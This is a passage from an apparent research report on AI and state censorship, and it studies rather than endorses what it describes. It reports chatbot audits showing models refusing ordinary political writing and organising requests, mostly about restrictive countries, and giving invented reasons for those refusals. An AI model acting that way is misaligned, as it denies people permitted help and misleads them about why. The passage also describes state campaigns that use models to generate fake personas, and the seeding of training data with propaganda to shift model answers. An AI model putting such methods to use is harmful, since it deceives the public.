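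The rules show what the government wants, and the companies' statements suggest they have at least partly complied. It is much harder to know how much this changes what people see. A patriotic video may be near the top because the platform put it there, because viewers enjoy it, or both. To find out, researchers would need to compare videos that were equally popular before the adjustment, which usually requires data that only the platform has. Feeds in other countries also rank posts by scores, so a government with enough power over a platform could impose the same kind of rule there. In a democracy, the platform could challenge the rule in court.

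### From volunteer commentators to generated ones

Chinese officials have long used people to flood online discussions. Some commentators are paid and others are government employees. Ohlberg also describes a network of 20 million part-time volunteers organised through the Communist Youth League. Much of this work already runs on software. When monitoring detects a growing complaint, an administrator can use a system called "Army Dog" to send commentators talking points, tell them when and where to post, and track what they do. Another app let users share approved stories about Xinjiang with one click.

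Language models mainly change how the comments in these campaigns are written. If 500 volunteers paste the same sentence under a video, readers will notice. A model can write 500 different versions in the voices of pensioners, students and nurses. It can also maintain invented personas with jobs, home towns and months of harmless posts about food or football, so a suspicious reader who checks a commenter's profile may find what looks like an ordinary neighbour. Other models can supply news for these personas to share. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that used an AI-generated newsreader in videos about Africa, though that campaign targeted foreign audiences.

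Ohlberg concludes that most Chinese systems are still partly automatic and that the fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing. AI may help the state less at home than abroad. Foreign campaigns lack staff who write other languages well, and they have to hide from platforms that look for fake accounts. At home, the state has millions of people who write Chinese and platforms that must obey its rules. It can also delete replies that expose a fake comment, which it generally cannot do on foreign platforms.

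### What the GoLaxy files show

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages in Chinese. They appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says Goldstein took them to the political scientist Brett Benson, who was sceptical at first. An employee angry about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked the documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein and Benson have since made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

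GoLaxy seems to have collected data mostly on people in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, although much of the attention went to its profiles of members of the US Congress. The company claimed to gather 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat and tens of millions of pieces of data from Weibo. It also said its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could follow political debates, select individual targets and quickly produce replies.

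The files describe two campaigns that aimed at least partly to influence opinion inside China's borders. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's policies, partly to build public support for "zero Covid". China later abandoned the policy under public pressure. Facebook is blocked in mainland China, so the campaign probably reached few people living under lockdown.

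Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The New York Times, however, could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had automatically written or distributed any propaganda. Most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what the company can do with today's models. Ohlberg adds that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on Facebook, and that researchers who examined its accounts found them at an early stage of development.

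GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong, but it removed references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to sell automated propaganda to the state, and reasonable evidence that it ran some campaigns. They may exaggerate how well the product works, because GoLaxy was describing its own product.

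### A police account on ChatGPT

OpenAI can see what people ask its models, so it sometimes learns about operations that leave few public traces. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned ChatGPT account whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including flooding critical conversations with pro-party or irrelevant posts and falsely reporting dissidents' accounts for breaking platform rules. The operations ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers.

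According to Taiwan News, the operations covered Weibo, WeChat and more than 300 foreign platforms, and produced millions of posts. These figures come from one user's reports, and an official writing for superiors may inflate them. OpenAI found some matching activity online, but in the campaign it traced most closely, against a Japanese politician, the most popular YouTube video had four views. Posts on Weibo could have drawn more views, since the platform would have less reason to remove them, but the investigation did not measure their effect.

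OpenAI's 2025 report is weaker evidence of deployment. One user wanted help with promotional material for a "probe" that would scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used the probe, and called its findings a "limited snapshot". OpenAI cannot see what officials do with Chinese models on their own machines, and it competes with the companies that make those models.

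OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who were probably employees of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Their posts targeted Americans and Chinese people overseas, but the arrangement matches the outsourcing that Ohlberg found in domestic monitoring.

### Russia's unfinished monitoring system

Russia has had more trouble automating this work. The Insider reports that the FSB, the domestic security service, hired a company in Kazan to build a system called "Spider". It was supposed to gather Russian and foreign news, combine it with secret FSB material, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The developers could not make the public and secret parts work together reliably, and the project stopped. Duty officers went back to writing daily summaries with their existing collection tools.

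The best-known Russian spending figure, about 2 billion roubles ($24 million), is the estimated cost of a national video surveillance platform, so it does not measure Russia's spending on monitoring speech. By May 2026, only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI. Technical experts also told The Insider that the internet regulator's filters lack the computing power to run all traffic through complex models in real time. The regulator can still analyse stored traffic later and use the results to block websites. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) also finds a gap between Russia's AI ambitions and its abilities, though it studies campaigns abroad.

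In Belarus, security services use automated scripts to collect messages, comments and reactions from the messaging service Telegram and compare them with their databases to find opponents, according to The Insider. Such a system can frighten people into silence without advanced AI, even if it misses most critical posts, because no one knows which messages it will find.

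## Audits of what AI models say and refuse to say about governments

Anyone can ask a chatbot about a massacre and record the answer, whereas outsiders need leaked files to learn how governments sort and drown out human speech. Audit studies put the same questions to several AI systems, or in several languages, and compare the answers. Most audits so far concern Chinese models and Chinese politics, but American models also have limits on what they say about politics, including some that no government is known to have requested.

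### Nine models and 145 questions about China

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). The researchers held 100 conversations with each model except Ernie Bot, from which they could only get fewer, and shuffled the questions each time.

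The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

Some answers left out every key fact. The key facts about Gao Yu, for instance, were that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. Pan and Xu found three kinds of these completely wrong answers. Refutations dispute the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Avoidances don't address the subject directly. A model asked about internet censorship wrote that the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks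 foreign sites. Fabrications are made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, but only about 8% of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were, which is within the 6–10% range of the GPT models. Models also invent facts when they have seen too little text on a subject, so the story about the Japanese scientist could have arisen without anyone ordering it.

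Pan and Xu tested two explanations that do not involve orders to companies. One is that Chinese models learn from Chinese text, which rarely covers these subjects. If that fully explained why they refuse more often than American models, most of the gap should disappear in English. The Chinese models did refuse less often in English, but the drop was much smaller than the gap. This test is not decisive, because a model can use what it learned in one language when answering in another.

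Weaker technology cannot explain most of the Chinese models' refusals. If the cause were weaker technology or different customers, the models should also do badly on harmless questions. Thirty of the 145 questions were less sensitive, covering subjects such as regulations and historical events that Baidu's censored search engine still lists. Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap with American models shrank. Gaps in training data are harder to rule out, because the subjects that censors delete from the web are both sensitive and rare in the data. Still, missing data better explains why a model would invent a scientist than why it would apologize and refuse to answer.

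ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model whose tested version predated China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The rules may have made later models more cautious, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

### Have newer models become more open?

Apart from DeepSeek and GPT-4o, all the models in that audit date from 2023. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *InfoOps Bench*. They asked them to write social media posts making 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The table shows how often some of the models wrote the post with the claim intact.

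| Model and developer | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

Two of the three Chinese developers still heavily restrict criticism of China. Part of Kimi's result comes from Moonshot's service filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests. Three years after the rules took effect, GLM 5.2, a descendant of ChatGLM, criticises China on request about as often as Google's model. That makes ChatGLM's early release date a less convincing explanation for its low refusal rate.

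But Quelle and colleagues tested only in English. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, suggests that GLM behaves very differently in Chinese. The study put the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models and measured how often material about China displaced material about the place in question. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia's commitment to peace and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, such displacement occurred in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen's stayed at about 14%. Claude, an AI model, scored the answers, and each question was asked only once in each language, so small differences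 between models mean little.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, likewise reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% when prompted in English. Differences between the Chinese and English text that models learn from may explain part of the gap.

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Journalists asked DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 questions on about 30 topics. The report does not give refusal rates, and a reading of 100 or so answers could miss a difference of degree between languages.

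When testers asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, it gave two nearly identical replies that described China's judiciary as independent and never mentioned her name. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". In July 2025, at the height of a scandal over lead poisoning in hundreds of children, DeepSeek said the government was protecting people's health and had already taken steps to investigate. It answered follow-up questions about who was responsible just as vaguely.

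Refusals to answer are easy to confuse with false answers in such tests. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer. A chatbot that declines to answer leaves the user uninformed, which is bad, but it doesn't tell them that the false claim is true.

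### The same request with one detail changed

Comparing Chinese models with American ones can't show what caused a refusal, because the models differ in so many ways. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each model with itself. In September 2026, they reported tests of four Chinese models, four American models and two small open-weight models. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an "ordinary citizen" on 18 topics, including pensions, housing prices and voter identification.

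Each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and either supported or opposed a government policy. It asked for help either writing an opinion piece or organising other people, for instance for a petition, a strike or a peaceful rally. The versions for different places differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics would not explain this difference.

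The next table shows how often the Chinese models refused each kind of request, averaged over the three kinds of place.

| | Writing an opinion piece | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

A message's potential to help people organise (its collective-action potential) raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points on average, while opposition to the government raised it by 15.

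The refusals to help organise a peaceful rally *for* the government fit the theory that rulers fear coordination itself. Models trained only to protect the government's reputation should have helped. But workers who gather to thank the government for a higher minimum wage find out who else will turn up, and next month they could use the same contact list to demand unpaid wages. Chinese social media censors similarly deleted posts about protests whether the posts supported or attacked the state.

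To check whether the models were more likely to refuse requests about organising of any kind, Liu and colleagues included harmless activities such as a charity book drive for a library. Requests about organising others for these activities were refused only 8 points more often than requests about working on them alone. However, there were only 12 harmless requests, and the difference between the political and harmless cases was not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounted for there being only four Chinese models.

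The effect of organising also differed greatly among those four. When a request involved organising, the refusal rate rose by 49 percentage points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi. It did not rise for DeepSeek, which refused 90% of requests about China regardless of type. Doubao went further than the others by refusing even to label requests as organising or not, in 61 of 72 attempts involving political organising in China.

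American models showed a weaker version of both patterns. They refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. They also refused more often when a request involved organising, by about 22 percentage points if the activity opposed the government and about 7 if it supported it. Among Chinese models, organising raised refusals at least as much when the activity supported the government (30 points) as when it opposed it (24 points).

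When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the effect of organising hardly changed, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. Part of this drop is misleading, because in more than a fifth of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, the models gave heavily qualified, partial help instead of refusing. An audit that only searches for the word "sorry" would miss these answers. Counting them as unhelpful widens the gap to 32 points.

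Rankings of AI models by censorship are also fragile because they can depend on which models are included. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked models for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, and compared how often they refused these requests and harmful but non-political ones. The Chinese models seemed 18 points more cautious about politics than the American ones, but this could easily have been chance, and the difference vanished without GPT-4o and Gemini. The effects the researchers found by changing one detail do not depend on which American models they chose for comparison.

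### American models and other countries' speech laws

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. Meta had no role in the research.

The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they picked four targets, such as a named leader, an office or a ruling party. They asked for a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, opinions about the target, and material that justified or joked about violence. They repeated every request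 five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers.

The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused flyers more often than limericks, which again suggests that they are more likely to refuse requests involving collective action. For opinions and violence, refusal rates were about the same for both groups. Allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusing a flyer or limerick were almost nine times as high for the restrictive group. With only ten places, that estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with anything from about three to 27 times.

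Some models account for much more of the gap than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of these requests for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, and Grok 4 Fast refused none for either. The report's figures for several other models are inconsistent. For example, the text says Gemini 3 Flash refused no such requests, but a table gives a rate of 25% for Taiwan. The overall gap is therefore more reliable than a ranking of companies.

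Speech laws alone do not explain the pattern. Taiwan protects political criticism, but Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdoğan that the researchers requested, even though Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president. Models may be responding to how dangerous a subject sounds in their training text, where Taiwan is often mentioned alongside war.

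The models' stated reasons for refusing did not help identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan with the explanation, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy in refusing a request from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Models generate such explanations the same way they generate any other text, so the explanations may have no connection to what caused the refusal, though users could easily mistake them for company policy.

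This matters for an exile in Brisbane who wants to protest against the Saudi government, the kind of case the Oversight Board emphasises. It may matter more inside the restrictive countries. A Thai student knows that local newspapers must be careful about the king, and a foreign chatbot may be the easiest outside source to consult. If that chatbot is just as careful, the Thai government has gained some control over a source abroad without contacting its developer. In China, where people need special software to reach most American chatbots, the people affected would be those who had already made the effort to get round censorship.

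That is an inference, because the researchers asked only in English and only from Australia. A Thai user writing in Thai might get more or fewer refusals. The study also tested whether models would help people criticise a government, but not whether they would describe its record, so a chatbot that refuses to write a flyer criticising Cambodia's rulers may still describe how they banned the main opposition party.

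A developer could defend some of these refusals as protecting users. Insulting the Thai king can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a student who prints a flyer may not have thought about that. But a model could warn the student and still write the flyer, leaving the decision to the student. When models gave opinions, they often mixed safety advice with political judgment, even though danger is a reason to stay home and does not make a grievance less justified. They were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest in restrictive countries, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

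All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China's authorities were favourable, compared with only 2% of Grok 4 Fast's. A person who relied on either model alone would get a very one-sided view of those authorities.

### From test questions to real conversations

How often a model refuses questions can depend on how it is accessed. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a test unrelated to politics, Kimi K2.6 refused no questions when accessed through an intermediary but refused 20 when accessed directly through its developer, Moonshot. Eight of the 20 concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

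Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and the Oversight Board all tested models through developer interfaces (APIs) instead of the public apps. The Board also switched off the cloud companies' filters. All three studies' results are therefore closer to what a company building its own product would encounter. People using a Chinese chatbot in China may face more restrictions, such as losing a whole conversation, which Pan and Xu saw in manual tests.

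Audits also don't measure how often people encounter refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60% of sensitive political questions, but only one question in 1,000 is sensitive. It will refuse six questions in every 10,000 for political reasons, and most users will never notice, but those refusals may still matter. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a banned subject may ask about it mainly to test the chatbot, so they lose little when it refuses. Someone who has just come across the name Liu Xiaobo and wants to know who he was loses much more.

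AI models sometimes refuse to answer questions that aren't political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

Audits cannot establish the cause of a refusal, even when researchers change only one detail of the request. Llama's refusals to criticise the king of Cambodia could have arisen without anyone at Meta thinking about Cambodia. To show that a government was responsible, researchers would need the company's internal instructions, or tests of the same model just before and after an official demand.

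Experiments on people can test what readers do after seeing a chatbot's response. After a refusal, for example, a user might give up, try another chatbot or become more curious.

### Disclosure, notices and even-handedness

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output, from training to everyday use, and to say how they responded. Google, Meta and X already publish information on government requests to remove content. Disclosure by AI companies would help against written demands, since a company that has to report a demand to soften answers about a president has a reason to resist it.

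Yet a count of government requests is less informative for a model than for a social network, because a single request to retrain a model can alter millions of answers, far more than an order to delete 50 posts would affect. A useful report would include sample answers from before and after the change. Reports would also miss companies that guess what a government wants and act before it asks, as happens in much of China's delegated enforcement. The governments that interfere most can forbid companies to report the interference.

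The Board also recommends telling users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and naming the country and the restriction. Meta began giving similar notices about removed posts in 2024. Such notices could counter censorship, because people who know that something is missing have a reason to look elsewhere. A company can easily add a notice for a service filter or a hidden instruction, since it knows the restriction exists, but not for a tendency that the model learned from its training text and nobody at the company has noticed. Asking the model to write the notice would only produce more explanations like the one about Erdoğan.

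Companies need to audit their own models for unintended habits before release, as the Board also proposes. The simplest audit uses Liu and colleagues' method of changing only the country or leader and checking whether the answer changes. But a model can pass this test whether it writes every flyer or refuses them all. According to the Board, Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and Claude models often declined to give opinions about leaders. Grok 4 Fast almost always gave one, and xAI says it aims to maximise users' control. Both approaches treat governments alike in some sense, but each will seem wrong to some users.

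Peters and colleagues offer a more exact definition for elections, calling a model even-handed if it explains every party's position equally well, whatever the party's ideology and the language of the answer. They gave models a passage setting out a party's position, then replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A". Because the passage stays the same, any change in the quality of the explanation must come from what the model already associates with the name. They found such differences in the German and Dutch tests, including when they asked for answers in English. The models scored about 98% for impartiality overall, but they tended to tone down strong political language, which changes how a radical party sounds more than how a moderate one does.

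A political party is the best authority on its own position, but nobody has the same authority on how many people died in Beijing in June 1989. A model that gave equal space to the government's account and witnesses' accounts would look balanced but mislead readers about the evidence. A model that weighed the evidence would contradict the government, and officials could then call it biased. The same problem arises in democracies when one party makes more false claims than another, since a model that judges each claim on its merits will correct that party more often.

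Whoever writes the reference answers therefore decides much of the result. Russia's draft test of "traditional values" would also compare a model's answers with approved ones, and it could be described as a check for foreign bias. Companies can make their own tests more credible by publishing the questions, answers and scoring rules, so that outsiders who disagree about what is fair can rescore the answers by a different standard.

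## Studies of how state media enters AI models through training data

A government can influence chatbots through the text they learn from, as well as by giving orders to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not answer to Chinese regulators, but their models learn from pages across the web, including pages from China.

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts studied an early form of this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained the same kind of language software separately on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that follows the censors' rules, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software learned which words tend to appear in similar contexts, and the adjectives it associated with ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action differed greatly between the two encyclopedias. It had picked up a political slant from text alone, though censorship may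 not explain the whole difference, because different people write the two encyclopedias.

Both researchers later worked on a much larger project, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May. It reports six studies of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects. The studies used about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. Commercial newspapers had printed some of the scripted articles, so a newspaper's name does not always show who wrote its text.

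### Official text in the training data

Study 1 looked for these articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset that its makers had already cleaned and deduplicated. The researchers compared five-word sequences in the articles with those in about 189 million Chinese-language documents, and counted a match when the similarity score reached 0.2. Two documents with 100 different five-word sequences each would reach this threshold if they shared 20. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

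More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but was about 3% to 24% for those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. A model trained on this dataset therefore gets much of its wording about party congresses from the party.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most contained passages of official text alongside other material, and some may have shared only stock phrases with it. A page that quoted an official statement to criticise it could also count as a match.

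When the researchers looked for text copied from both state media and the Chinese-language Wikipedia, documents matching state media outnumbered those matching Wikipedia by 12 to one. A comparison with only Wikipedia's own pages gave a ratio of 41 to one, which exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles.

Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Study 2 tested what five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could recite. The researchers chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that were most distinctive of state-coordinated articles. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, even though the state's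 phrases were harder to guess.

Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mainly passages that appear many times. These results are therefore good evidence that the models learned from official text, but they do not measure how much of it the training data contained, because the researchers picked phrases that a model was likely to memorise.

### Giving a model more state news

A model can recite a slogan without adopting its point of view. For Study 3, the researchers changed a model's training data to see whether its answers changed too. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and gave copies of it extra pretraining on three sets of documents:

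- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years;
- random Chinese web pages from CulturaX that belonged to neither group.

After the same post-training in English, each copy answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of a Llama model that had not had the extra pretraining, and chose whichever answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text made no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so.

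The researchers trained copies of a model on 64,000 documents each of web pages, unscripted news or scripted news, then asked, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and called the political system a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training data, so it provides the direct causal evidence that state text can shift a model's answers. The scripted and unscripted news covered similar events under the same media system, so comparing them shows that something in the scripted wording had its own effect.

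But Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and later training tends to weaken what a model learned earlier. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among trillions of words, and the developer does far more post-training. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they concede they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

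The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less so in Korean. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these languages share some tokens with simplified Chinese. A government's text can therefore change the answers given to people who do not read its language.

### The same question in Chinese and English

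If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should favour the Chinese government more when they answer in Chinese. In Study 4, the researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing its original language. They picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

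The researchers then used AI judges to test more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable for 69% of questions with Claude Sonnet, 84% with GPT-4o and 88% with Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much.

Only the language of the question changed, so it must have caused the difference, but the experiment cannot show that state media was the reason. Chinese writers might praise their government more than foreigners do even without any scripts, or developers might do less post-training in Chinese. English text has its own slants, so the English answer is a comparison and may not be accurate.

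Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear preference of this kind for Britain or the United States. This makes state media a more likely explanation, because national pride would not explain why Chinese text portrays North Korea favourably, but friendly coverage in China's official media might.

Study 5 repeated the test with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slanted answer can end up in an essay that other people read. WildChat's users are not typical Chinese citizens,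 though, because ChatGPT is hard to reach from mainland China.

### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

Study 6 tested whether the pattern holds outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Hungary and Norway. They asked four models 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

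The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to answer questions about its government in the national language compared with English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, political culture and the amount of text online. To test whether models are simply more polite in languages they know less well, the researchers asked about China and the United States in the same languages and did not find the same pattern. The result held with other measures of press freedom, and mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

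Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. That seems reasonable, since politeness would not explain the memorised phrases, and national pride would not explain the Llama experiment. The size of the effect in commercial models is still unknown, because nobody outside the companies can train GPT or Claude without state media and compare the results.

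The published tests mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer models for the project's website. *Model Audit* reports that all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Both exclude questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused as many as a third of the questions in the cross-national test.

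According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases than older ones did. Part of the increase could come from a change in method, because the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, allowed them longer replies, and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary web phrases is more reliable, because each model completed both under the same conditions.

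DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the least informative results. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In the *Nature* article, DeepSeek-R1 likewise gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. A government with power over the developer does not have to rely on newspaper articles to slowly influence the model.

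### Why languages with one home country are most exposed

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and uses a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

A government has less influence over what a model learns about its country when people abroad write in the same language. Nicaragua's government can close newspapers at home, but journalists in Mexico and Spain keep writing about Nicaragua in Spanish, the language a Nicaraguan would use with a chatbot. Turkmen speakers have far fewer alternatives to state media. Suppose a language has 10,000 web pages about its country's president, and 9,000 of them repeat official text. A model trained on these pages would learn about the president mostly from official accounts. If a foreign government added 9,000 pages to the millions in English about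 the American president, the share of pages repeating its message would still be tiny.

Independent journalism is also becoming harder to use as training data. State news sites are often free to read because they do not need subscribers. Independent newspapers put articles behind paywalls, and some, like *The New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. A developer that collects only free, legally safe text may therefore end up with a larger share of state media in its training data.

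The same mechanism can spread good information. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public institutions other than state media also influence models, and that it again mattered whether a language was spoken mainly in one country. If a health ministry is the main source on vaccines in its language, a model will probably learn the ministry's advice, whether or not that advice is sound.

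### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote its articles for human readers. Russia may already have tried to plant text for AI systems. The main suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

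A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made the best-known claim about the network's success. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims a third of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow who had an interest in making the method sound powerful. He had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

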